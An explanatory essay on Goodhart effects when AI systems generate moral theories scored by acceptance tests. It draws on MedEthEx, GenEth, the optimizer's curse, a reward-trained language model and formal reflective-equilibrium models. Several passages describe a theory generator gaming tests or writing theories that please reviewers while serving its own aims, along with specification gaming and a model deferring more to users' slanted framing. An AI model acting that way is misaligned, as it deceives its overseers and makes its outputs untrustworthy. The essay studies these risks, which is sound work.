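# Goodhart effects when AI systems optimize moral theories to pass acceptance tests

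## Goodhart placeholder

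## Moral theories made by machines, the tests they face, and Goodhart's law

A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right or wrong and why. According to utilitarianism, for example, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Philosophers have long tested such theories by looking for contradictions and by checking whether their implications match firm convictions about particular cases. An artificial intelligence (AI) system could write thousands of candidate theories, and people could keep the ones that do best on the same tests.

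Goodhart's law, a principle from economics, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Likewise, as an AI system gets better at producing moral theories that pass acceptance tests, the theories may fit the tests more closely without getting any closer to the truth about morality.

A *theory generator* is an AI system that produces candidate moral theories or principles. An *acceptance test* is a stated check that a theory must pass before people adopt or rely on it. The *target* is the property people want the tests to detect, which is truth or, on some views, justification. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the target, such as a consistency score or a reviewer's rating. *Selection pressure* is any process that favours theories with good scores, whether training, search or picking the highest-scoring of many candidates.

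No one appears to have published an experiment that optimized an AI system to produce whole moral theories and then tested whether the theories got better. The available evidence consists of general mathematical results about optimization, experiments on related tasks, and philosophical argument, so most conclusions about systems that generate moral theories are drawn by analogy.

### How the arrangement works

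The basic arrangement has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. The theory generator proposes candidate theories or principles.
2. Acceptance tests give each candidate a score, or just a pass or a fail.
3. People, or another program, keep the best scorers and drop the rest.
4. The scores feed back into the generator through training, so that its next candidates resemble the earlier winners.

Without the fourth step, the generator doesn't change, and the pressure comes only from the number of candidates. Training changes the generator, and it can apply a lot of pressure even if no one compares the candidates.

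An early and very small example is MedEthEx, a program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen built to advise on one medical dilemma (*An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006). A competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program described each option by how far it satisfied or violated three duties: avoiding harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. It received four cases with agreed answers, plus the same four with the options swapped as examples of wrong answers, and searched for a rule that covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

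The resulting rule tells the health worker to challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. It also covered the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. If a new case had gone against the rule, the trainers would have added the case and the program would have revised the rule. (GenEth, a later program in the same line of work, faced a test by ethicists.)

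Selection pressure in MedEthEx was slight, and a person could check every case by hand. Even so, the program had to generalize to cases between those it was trained on. One part of its rule, which Anderson and colleagues call "somewhat speculative", extended well beyond the case that produced it because nothing in the data ruled the extension out. Every theory that fits a finite set of cases has parts that extend beyond the data in this way, and a larger theory has more of them.

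### The usual tests

Anderson and colleagues set four requirements for a theory that guides action. It should be consistent, never judging the same act in the same circumstances to be both right and wrong. It should be complete, with an answer for any dilemma, and practical enough for people to follow. Its verdicts should also agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. An *intuition* is a judgment about a case or principle that serves as evidence for or against a theory.

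They applied the tests to two well-known theories. Hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, is consistent and complete, and a computer can help make it practical. But most ethicists think it fails the intuition test, since it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. W. D. Ross's theory lists seven duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, any of which a stronger duty can override. Everyone finds the duties plausible, but Ross gave no procedure for settling conflicts between them. The theory could therefore fail all four tests, because an act can be right under one duty and wrong under another, there is no single answer, and a person can rationalize almost anything by ranking the convenient duty highest.

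Philosophers also use tests that are harder to write down. As Carlsmith describes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, they favour theories that are simple and have appealing general principles, and they give intuitions only limited weight. They revise their intuitions and principles in light of each other, hoping to reach *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which the two agree.

Current proposals for AI philosophy also use reviewers' approval as a test. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, suggests having human philosophers grade the quality of AI systems' reasoning and having developers modify the systems to make them more competent. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The scheme depends on people, and later machines, being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce.

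All of these tests are proxies. A computer can quickly check a formalized theory for contradictions, but a false theory can be free of them. Testing a theory against expert judgment works only where the experts agree, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. Carlsmith points out that people working on ethics never get the kind of empirical feedback that lets forecasters learn from mistakes. Observing where opinion settles doesn't show whether that opinion is right. Bentham's Bulldog, who is fairly optimistic about AI philosophy, concedes that careful reflection might only make beliefs more coherent, in which case a reasoner with bad starting points would still be wrong.

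### What it would mean to track moral truth

Philosophers disagree about what the tests should detect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. Many add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, a theory tracks moral truth if it matches facts independent of the tests, so it could pass every test and still be false.

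Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) quotes Christine Korsgaard's contrast between realists, who think a procedure is correct because it tracks independent truths, and constructivists, who think there are answers "because there are correct procedures for arriving at them". For constructivists, then, a theory tracks moral truth if it matches what the correct procedure would yield. Goodhart's law still matters on this view, because a list of dilemmas and a panel of graders may be a poor copy of that procedure.

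The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts anti-realist positions into three groups. Non-cognitivists think moral judgments do not aim at truth and may instead express, for example, approval or disapproval. Error theorists think moral judgments aim at truth but are never true. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on us, as the price of a diamond does, and some philosophers place constructivism here. On the first two views, there is no moral truth for a test to track, so it would need some other target, such as whether a theory is justified to the people who are to live by it. Whether any target exists becomes a pressing question once reflective equilibrium itself is the score.

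Moral realists also have to explain why our intuitions would match independent moral truths. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) argued that natural selection has deeply influenced what human beings value, and that if it did so without regard to such truths, any match would be a remarkable coincidence. Realists can reply that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, but Street answers that this is bad science. Some realists respond that the match is no coincidence if cooperation and social bonds are in fact valuable. The dispute is unresolved. If Street's argument works against realism, agreement with intuition, the fourth of the Andersons' and Armen's tests, was a loose proxy for moral truth before any machine began to optimize for it.

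### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law began as Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. A common example is IBM's old practice of paying programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write long programs.

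Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a *Goodhart effect* as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal, G, and its proxy, a metric M. Here, a weakening of that relationship also counts. The paper considers a regulator who keeps only the options whose M exceeds some threshold, and it distinguishes four ways the relationship can fail. Its examples concern things like wind speeds and school tests, but each variant has a counterpart among moral theories.

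In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so an option with a very high score probably has both high quality and a lucky error. Suppose a thousand theories face the same hundred dilemmas. The theory that agrees best with the ethicists will usually be good, but it will also have had some luck in which dilemmas the examiners chose. Manheim and Garrabrant say that only an exact metric avoids this effect.

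In the extremal variant, strong selection picks options from a range where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Among theories that philosophers have published, greater consistency may well go with more careful thought. But the theory that every act is permissible is as consistent as a theory can be, because it never classes any act as wrong and so never classes an act as both right and wrong. A generator that optimized hard for consistency alone could end up with this theory, which is too unlike the published ones for their pattern to apply.

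Causal Goodhart effects arise when the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, an institute might notice that reviewers approve of theories with many worked examples. They do so because thorough authors tend to produce both good theories and plenty of examples. If the institute then instructs its generator to attach twenty examples to every theory, the number of examples no longer indicates thoroughness.

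The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a government might license only AI advisers whose moral principles pass a test built from published dilemmas. A company that wants the licence could tune its system to those dilemmas and leave the system's other principles unchanged. A theory generator with its own aims could in principle do something similar by writing a theory that pleases the reviewers and also permits what serves those aims.

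Much public discussion of AI deception concerns that last possibility. The first two variants require no second party and no intent to mislead. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the old story of the genie. The genie can spoil a wish without being evil or trying to spoil it, because it looks for outcomes that score very high on what the wish literally specifies, and the specification is unusually likely to be wrong about those outcomes.

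### Picking the best of a thousand theories

Decision analysts call the regressional effect the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a person who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect disappointment because of the selection process, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their smallest example, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

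Moral theories presumably differ in quality, so a more useful model lets quality vary. Let a theory's true quality G and the test's error e be independent standard normal variables (bell curves with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one). The score is M = G + e. Variances of independent variables add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 theories averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6.

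The winner's true quality is much lower than its score. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the best estimate of the quality G, given a score M, is M/2. On average, the winning theory has a quality of about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of its score are error.

| Theories tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
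| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Selection still helped a great deal. A theory picked at random has an average quality of zero, and one with a quality of 2.3 is better than about 99% of the field. A perfect test would have found a theory with a quality of 3.24, so the noisy test achieved most of the possible improvement. The mistake is believing the winner's score. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) is clear, in a post titled *The optimizer's curse*, that the curse does not consist in making bad decisions. Someone who takes the score of 4.6 at face value will trust the theory twice as much as it deserves, and the gap in points between score and quality widens as the search grows.

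This fairly benign result assumes that the error is no larger than the real differences between theories, and that the test is equally noisy for every theory. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the top-scoring theory of 1,000 scores about 10 on average but has a true quality of about 1. Arbital gives an example of unequal noise with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five are worth minus $20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. The option with the highest estimate is a bad one about nine times in ten. The moral counterpart of a bad option would be a theory so abstract, or so far from ordinary cases, that reviewers can hardly tell what it implies. Reviewers' scores for such theories would vary widely, so these theories would fill the top of the ranking.

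The effect of optimizing a metric also depends on how its error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that if very large errors are common enough, optimizing the metric further can become useless for the goal or even harm it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that error is independent of the goal. That assumption looks doubtful for moral theories, since a smooth style of argument might both raise a reviewer's rating and hide the flaws that ought to lower it.

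Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for the curse by shrinking each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the model above, that means halving the score, but working out that amount requires knowing how large the error is compared with the real differences in quality. A firm that overestimates the profit from its projects can learn how much to discount by comparing forecasts with later accounts, but no such record exists for moral theories. The mathematics implies that the curse affects moral theories too, at least if they have a true quality at all, but its size is unknown.

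### An experiment with moral arguments

One recent experiment comes close to the full arrangement, including the training. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a language model's moral judgment by rewarding it for good arguments. The Google DeepMind researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic literary works and used a logic solver to confirm that, as formalized, no action could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, wrote eight answers at a time, arguing each dilemma from an assigned standpoint such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The same model then compared every pair of answers for quality of argument, and training favoured the winners.

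The untrained model was a reasonable judge by ordinary standards. When human raters strongly preferred one of two human-written arguments, the model picked the same one in 93% of the pairs on which it reached a stable verdict.

Training made the model more decisive. Its answers used words like "must" and "should" more often and words like "because" and "though" less often. On ambiguous moral scenarios, swapping the order of the two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after, so a reviewer testing for that kind of consistency would have reported clear progress.

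Other measures barely changed or got worse. When given the same conflict from each side in turn, the model sided with whoever was telling the story 44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%. It accepted a user's slanted framing of a situation more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's question.

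Showing the original model four well-chosen examples, without any training, was another easy way to make it consistent. Order then changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases, and it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

The experiment involved no attempt to deceive. The researchers rewarded the model for argument quality, and consistency rose as a by-product, so the result does not show what happens when developers optimize for consistency directly. It does show that a model can do much better on a standard test of moral reasoning while its underlying judgments get no better, and perhaps slightly worse. The losses were small, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, once in each configuration. Their measures of sound judgment are also proxies, since the fable test accepts only one moral for each story. The researchers assigned the theories that the model argued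 for. A theory generator would choose the theory too, so selection pressure would act on the theory as well as the arguments.

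## A program that learned ethical principles and was tested by ethicists

The researchers in the Gemma experiment supplied the moral theories, whereas GenEth, the successor to MedEthEx, derived principles from cases. Five ethicists then compared its answers with their own. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built GenEth to help ethicists write principles for machines such as driver-assistance systems and care robots (*GenEth*, 2014).

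### Turning cases into numbers

Both programs reduce a dilemma to a comparison between two actions. MedEthEx scores each action on its three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In one training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on avoiding harm, −2 on doing good and +2 on respect for autonomy. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +2, +2 and −1. Accepting is the right answer here, so the program subtracted the second set of scores from the first and stored the case as (−4, −4, 3), using no other information about the patient.

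The right answers came from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflected a general consensus.

MedEthEx began with three duties and fixed scales, whereas GenEth begins with neither. An ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features, estimates how strongly each action has them, and marks the right action. GenEth uses this input to infer a duty to maximize or minimize each feature.

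Both programs learn by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. The agreed cases are the positive examples, and their swapped versions are the negative ones. GenEth starts with a rule so general that it ranks every action above every other. Step by step, it raises the minimum difference that the rule requires on some duty, until the rule covers no negative examples. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. An action is preferable if it satisfies at least one clause.

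The program stops tightening its rule once it fits the examples, so that the rule will also apply to new cases. Anderson and Anderson preferred this method to decision trees, another way of learning rules, partly because the tree's rule for their driving example covered fewer cases outside the training set. However, a rule can cover a case and still give the wrong answer.

### Six driving cases

In the driving example, a car's automated control can take over from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. Each number below is the right action's score on a duty minus the other action's score, so a positive number means the right action scores higher on that duty.

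| Case | Right action | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
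| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

After Case 1, the rule had a single condition: the preferable action must be no more than one point worse on autonomy. Case 2 broke that rule, since taking control was two points worse on autonomy and still right. The program therefore added a clause in favour of staying in lane. Case 3 introduced two new duties but left the rule as it was. After all six cases, the rule had five clauses, and an action was preferable to the alternative if it did any one of the following:

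- kept the car in its lane better;
- prevented a collision better;
- prevented harm to people better;
- kept to the speed limit better, while being at most one point worse at preventing harm;
- was at most one point worse on each of four duties: lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

Anderson and Anderson describe this principle as complete and consistent with respect to its training cases. "Consistent" here means only that the principle covers none of the six negative examples, and it can still give conflicting verdicts on other cases. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the automated control could steer the car back. Steering back ranks higher under the first clause because it keeps the lane better, but leaving the driver alone ranks higher under the third because it prevents harm better. GenEth treats two actions that outrank each other as equally good.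 *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) lets a machine choose any of the actions that tie for best, so under this principle the car may steer back and hit the pedestrian.

Ties like this are common. In all six cases, taking control lowers autonomy by two points. With that difference fixed, the scales allow 3,645 combinations of differences on the other four duties, and in 2,575 of them (71%) the principle ranks each action above the other. Many of these combinations may never occur on a road, but six cases clearly leave much undecided.

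The Andersons acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. In this example, an ethicist would only need to enter the pedestrian case, and the program would have to add a condition about harm to the first clause.

### When two cases contradict each other

Cases 3 and 5 both involve speeding. Suppose the ethicist had described them using only autonomy and the speed limit, each on a scale from −1 to +1. Taking control would then score −1 on autonomy and +1 on the speed limit in both cases, yet it is wrong in one and right in the other. GenEth detects contradictions of this kind. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist has to distinguish the cases by adding a new feature, such as the danger to the passenger on the way to hospital, or by widening a scale so that greatly exceeding the limit counts for more than ordinary speeding.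 The finished example does both.

Both repairs are sensible, but nothing in the program distinguishes morally relevant features from others that happen to separate the cases. Someone could invent a new duty for every case, on which the action judged right scores one point and every other action scores zero, and give each duty its own clause. The resulting principle would fit any finite list of verdicts, however bad, and would give no verdict on any other case. This is extreme overfitting, in which a theory fits the known cases so closely that it fails on new ones.

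Anyone can therefore always make a theory consistent with a set of cases by adding enough *degrees of freedom*, the parts of a theory that its maker can adjust to fit the data. GenEth is partly protected because a person must name each feature and would probably notice a silly one. A theory generator that chose its own features and was rewarded for consistency during training would not have that protection.

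### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. The Andersons' variant, the Ethical Turing Test, gives an ethicist and a program the same dilemmas. The program passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, though the Andersons set no exact pass mark. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, the treatment refusals that MedEthEx had dealt with, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%.

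That figure makes the program look better than it should, because 17 of the questions, about 60%, were training cases. GenEth fits its training cases by construction, so these questions could only test whether other ethicists shared the verdicts that the project had fed in. That is useful to know, but only the other 11 questions tested the program's generalizations, and just two of those were about driving. In one, the driver mildly exceeds the speed limit. In the other, a driver travelling alone starts to brake for a hay bale.

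One of the five judges was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 judgments (85%), each on between 21 and 25 of the 28 questions. This is still far better than guessing between two actions, which would average 14.

Anderson and Anderson emphasize that a majority of the five ethicists sided with the program in every one of the 28 dilemmas, but in six of them that majority depended on the project's own ethicist, who never disagreed with the program. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 dilemmas. None of these can have had more than two disagreements, or the majority would have gone against the program, so six had two and five had one. In the six with two, the four outside judges split evenly.

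Treatment refusals drew the most disagreement. Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine is unlikely to work in such a sensitive domain. But the MedEthEx team had assumed that the views of the project's ethicist reflected a general consensus in this domain, and the outside judges' answers cast some doubt on that.

The Andersons expected a better score from "simply rewording test questions to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved." This is reasonable, because an ethicist who imagines different facts from those in the program's numbers is answering a different question. But the new wording would also direct the ethicists towards the features the program uses and away from any it leaves out, so agreement could rise even if the principle did not improve.

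Anderson and Anderson (2015) report the same 28 questions and totals. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) put the approach into an eldercare robot, both simulated and real. They mention no new panel of ethicists in their abstract. A working robot shows that a machine can act on such a principle, but it doesn't show whether the principle is right.

### What a pass shows

The test compares verdicts, and very different principles can give the same verdicts. For example, two simple rules for the car could each rank the five duties and follow the highest-ranked duty on which the two actions differ. The first rule ranks preventing harm to people first, followed by preventing collisions, staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit and respecting autonomy. The second moves staying in lane to the top and leaves the others in the same order.

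Both rules give the right answer in all six training cases. Neither of the new driving questions involves a conflict between staying in lane and anyone's safety, so the rules give the same answers to all eight driving questions. Yet the second rule would steer the car back into the pedestrian. It is also free of contradictions and easy to follow, so it would do well on the Andersons' other requirements for a moral theory.

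The Andersons can answer that they never proposed to rely on test scores alone. They want machines to make decisions only where ethicists agree, and they expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. They also chose a method that lets anyone trace a verdict to the clause that produced it, and the clause to its cases. This is a real safeguard, because a reviewer puzzled by the first clause's verdict on the pedestrian could trace it to Case 2, about the weaving driver, and see that nobody was in the road in that case.

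Tracing is easy with five clauses and six cases, but much harder with a long theory that draws on thousands of judgments. The restriction to settled questions is also a limitation, because it excludes the disputes in which people would most want a new moral theory.

None of this amounts to a Goodhart effect. The ethicists' test was weak, but the Andersons describe no attempt to optimize for it. They report one principle for each domain, with no search through thousands of candidates for the one ethicists liked best and no retraining on the ethicists' disagreements. The optimizer's curse is therefore unlikely to have inflated the 88% much.

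The effect of strong selection pressure on such a test can only be inferred. A generator that searched widely for rules to pass the driving questions could find both the rule that puts people first and the one that prioritizes staying in the lane. Both would score the same, so which one the car followed would depend on something other than the test, such as brevity or chance.

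## Reflective equilibrium as a score to be maximized

GenEth revised its rules to fit the ethicists' verdicts, which stayed fixed. Philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium can also revise their judgments. If they are drawn to a principle and unsure about a judgment that conflicts with it, they may keep the principle and give up the judgment.

Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of inference. We drop a rule if it permits inferences we can't accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. John Rawls named the method and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Knight writes in the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium* that it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

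Rawls started from considered judgments, the ones people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit these judgments and corrects a few irregularities in them. In a wide equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from science and other parts of philosophy. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, called such theories "background theories".

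### A formula for equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned narrow reflective equilibrium into a computer model. The model has a fixed pool of sentences about some topic and their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences follow from which. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they currently accept. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool, and its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves.

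The model rates a theory and a set of commitments on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- *Account* is A = 1 − (d/n)², where n is the number of sentences, not counting negations. The distance d goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the person has no view.
- *Systematicity* is S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content. It rewards theories that derive a lot from a little.
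- *Faithfulness* is F = 1 − (g/n)², where g is the number of starting commitments that the person has since denied or dropped. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum, Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F, with weights that add up to 1.

The program first picks the theory with the highest Z while holding the commitments fixed, then picks the commitments with the highest Z while holding that theory fixed. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, choosing at random when options tie. Beisbart and colleagues proved that Z never falls and that the process always stops. They call a state a full equilibrium if no other state has a higher Z given the same starting point and its commitments match the theory's content exactly.

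### One starting point, two best states

One of their examples has seven sentences, labelled only with letters. A medical reading makes it easier to follow. Two of the sentences are general principles. *Choice* tells people always to do what a competent adult chooses for themselves, and *Life* tells them always to do what best protects life. The other five are judgments that the person starts with:

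- *Diagnosis*: doctors must tell patients their diagnosis if they ask.
- *Refusal*: doctors must accept a competent patient's refusal of life-saving treatment.
- *Treatment*: doctors must give life-saving treatment to patients who want it.
- *Seat belts*: the law may require adults to wear seat belts.
- *Rescue*: passers-by must help an unconscious stranger.

Choice implies Diagnosis, Refusal and Treatment, and rules out Seat belts. Life implies Treatment, Seat belts and Rescue, and rules out Refusal. The five judgments are consistent with one another, but neither principle implies all five, and the two principles contradict each other on Refusal and Seat belts.

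Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Their formulas then give these scores for one run of the program:

| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory becomes Life plus Diagnosis | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Commitments now include Life and reject Choice and Refusal | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
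| 3 | Theory becomes Life alone | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Commitments lose Diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

By the end, the person thinks doctors need not accept a competent refusal, and has no view on whether they must reveal a diagnosis. But the first step was a tie, and the program could have picked Choice plus Rescue instead. It would then have finished with Choice alone, no view on helping the unconscious stranger, and the belief that the law may not require seat belts. The two end states contradict each other on four of the seven sentences, yet both score 0.992.

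The order of the steps also mattered, because giving up one judgment reduced the loss in account from giving up the next. Leaving Diagnosis out of the theory would have lowered account by 0.086 at step 1, but lowered it by only 0.020 at step 3. By then the program had changed the other commitments to match the theory, and the formula penalizes a single mismatch lightly.

The method also does what its defenders want. For example, someone who accepts Life along with Diagnosis, Refusal and Treatment contradicts themselves, since Life rules out Refusal. In the highest-scoring state, they have replaced Life with Choice, which implies the other three judgments.

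### Larger simulations

Beisbart and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulations, one with random starting commitments and the other with random weights. The process reached a state with the highest possible Z in 95% of the first set and 88% of the second. Of these states, 75% in the first set and 65% in the second were full equilibria.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model much more widely, using 576,000 set-ups. A quarter of these used the original formulas, and the rest used three variants. The table gives the results for the original formulas as a share of all end points.

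| | 2021, random starts | 2021, random weights | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible Z | 95% | 88% | 76% |
| Full equilibrium | 71% | 57% | 9% |

The 2021 example was probably easy, because two principles together implied or ruled out everything else. Freivogel and Cacean generated 200 networks of sentences at random and tried 36 combinations of weights. But each network had only six to nine sentences, plus their negations, and Freivogel and Cacean warn against extrapolating to larger networks.

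Ties like the one between Choice and Life were common. With the original formulas, 62% of set-ups had more than one best state, and the average number was about five. When faithfulness had less weight, the best states were farther from the starting commitments and from one another. The process reached only 49% of the best states, so a more powerful search would have found many that it missed.

About 55% of the random starting commitments were consistent, compared with 74% of the best states. The rest of the best states had the highest possible score but still contained a contradiction, because the score rewards consistency only indirectly.

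Freivogel and Cacean also looked for "trivial" end points, in which the theory is a single sentence and that sentence is the person's only commitment. They regard these as a possible sign of "the model exploiting shortcomings in the underlying measures." AI researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means meeting the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. The shortcoming is that every theory with one principle gets the maximum score of 1 for systematicity, however little it implies. With the original formulas, fewer than 1% of end points were trivial. In a variant that removed the squares from the formulas and changed one sentence at a time, 32% of runs ended at a trivial point.

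### Changing the judgments to fit the theory

Z doesn't measure whether the theory is true. Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments, which the program can rewrite. Systematicity depends on the theory alone. Only faithfulness ties the result to anything the program can't change, and its weight in the example was 0.10.

Suppose all five starting judgments about doctors, seat belts and strangers are true. Then Choice and Life are both false, since each rules out one of the five. A theory can imply all five only by listing them as separate principles, and such a theory scores at most 0.820. The state built on Life scores 0.992, even though its only principle is false and it wrongly rejects Refusal. The true theory would beat it only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity.

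In the variants without squares, giving up a judgment that the theory doesn't imply lowers the account penalty by 1 and raises the faithfulness penalty by at most 1. Freivogel and Cacean prove that if account has the larger weight, this change always raises the score, and every best state is a full equilibrium. The optimizer can then overrule any judgment that lowers the score. If faithfulness has the larger weight, every best state keeps all the starting judgments, including any that contradict each other, so the optimizer can't correct mistakes in them. The original formulas make the transition between these cases gradual, but the trade-off remains.

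Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to choose the weights. They suggest, among other options, looking for weights that make the results as plausible as possible and match what supporters of the method expect. This is reasonable for philosophers who want to understand reflective equilibrium, and their model was offered as a proof of concept rather than as a way to train machines. In a theory generator, however, the weights would be additional parameters to adjust, and a developer who liked a particular theory could find weights under which it scored highest.

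Moral judgments should be open to revision. Many people once felt sure that slavery was acceptable, and a method that protected every starting judgment would have protected that one. The danger arises when the same process proposes the theory, revises the judgments used to test it, and is scored on how well they agree.

### When agreement is evidence

People treat coherence as a sign of truth, often with good reason. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, imagines three unreliable witnesses to a robbery. One says John was at the scene, another that he has a gun, and the third that he put a large sum in the bank soon afterwards. Together their reports are quite convincing. But Olsson points out that a well-written novel can be more coherent than reality.

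Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Steve, the probability that Steve did it rises from 10% to 50%. If a second witness independently names Steve, it rises to 90%. It stays at 50% if the second witness is only repeating the first, or if the detective discards statements until one matches and then reports the match. If the witnesses are guessing blindly, their agreement leaves the probability at 10%. As the philosopher C. I. Lewis held, coherence can increase the credibility that statements already have but can't create it.

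Step 2 of the medical example resembles the detective's search for a matching statement. Account rose to a perfect 1 because the program had replaced the person's judgments with the theory's consequences, so the match was no evidence for the theory. When several AI models trained on similar text produce the same view, their agreement may not be independent evidence for it either.

Some philosophers hoped for a general rule that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. Olsson and, separately, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, even if the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility. According to *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his proof also assumes that the degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported claims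 and their combinations. Critics reply that the proof relies on a special model of witnesses, so its scope is in dispute. Agreement can still be useful evidence, as the jump from 50% to 90% shows, but a higher coherence score doesn't by itself guarantee a better theory.

Moral judgments could be in a worse position than the witnesses' testimony, because it is unclear how credible they are to begin with. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed this objection using the example of the judgment that killing at random is morally required. According to Knight, the standard method would have to accept this judgment as a starting point if someone sincerely held it after calm thought. In the formal model, a person who started with only this judgment could adopt it as their one principle, accept everything that followed from it, and score a perfect 1 regardless of the weights.

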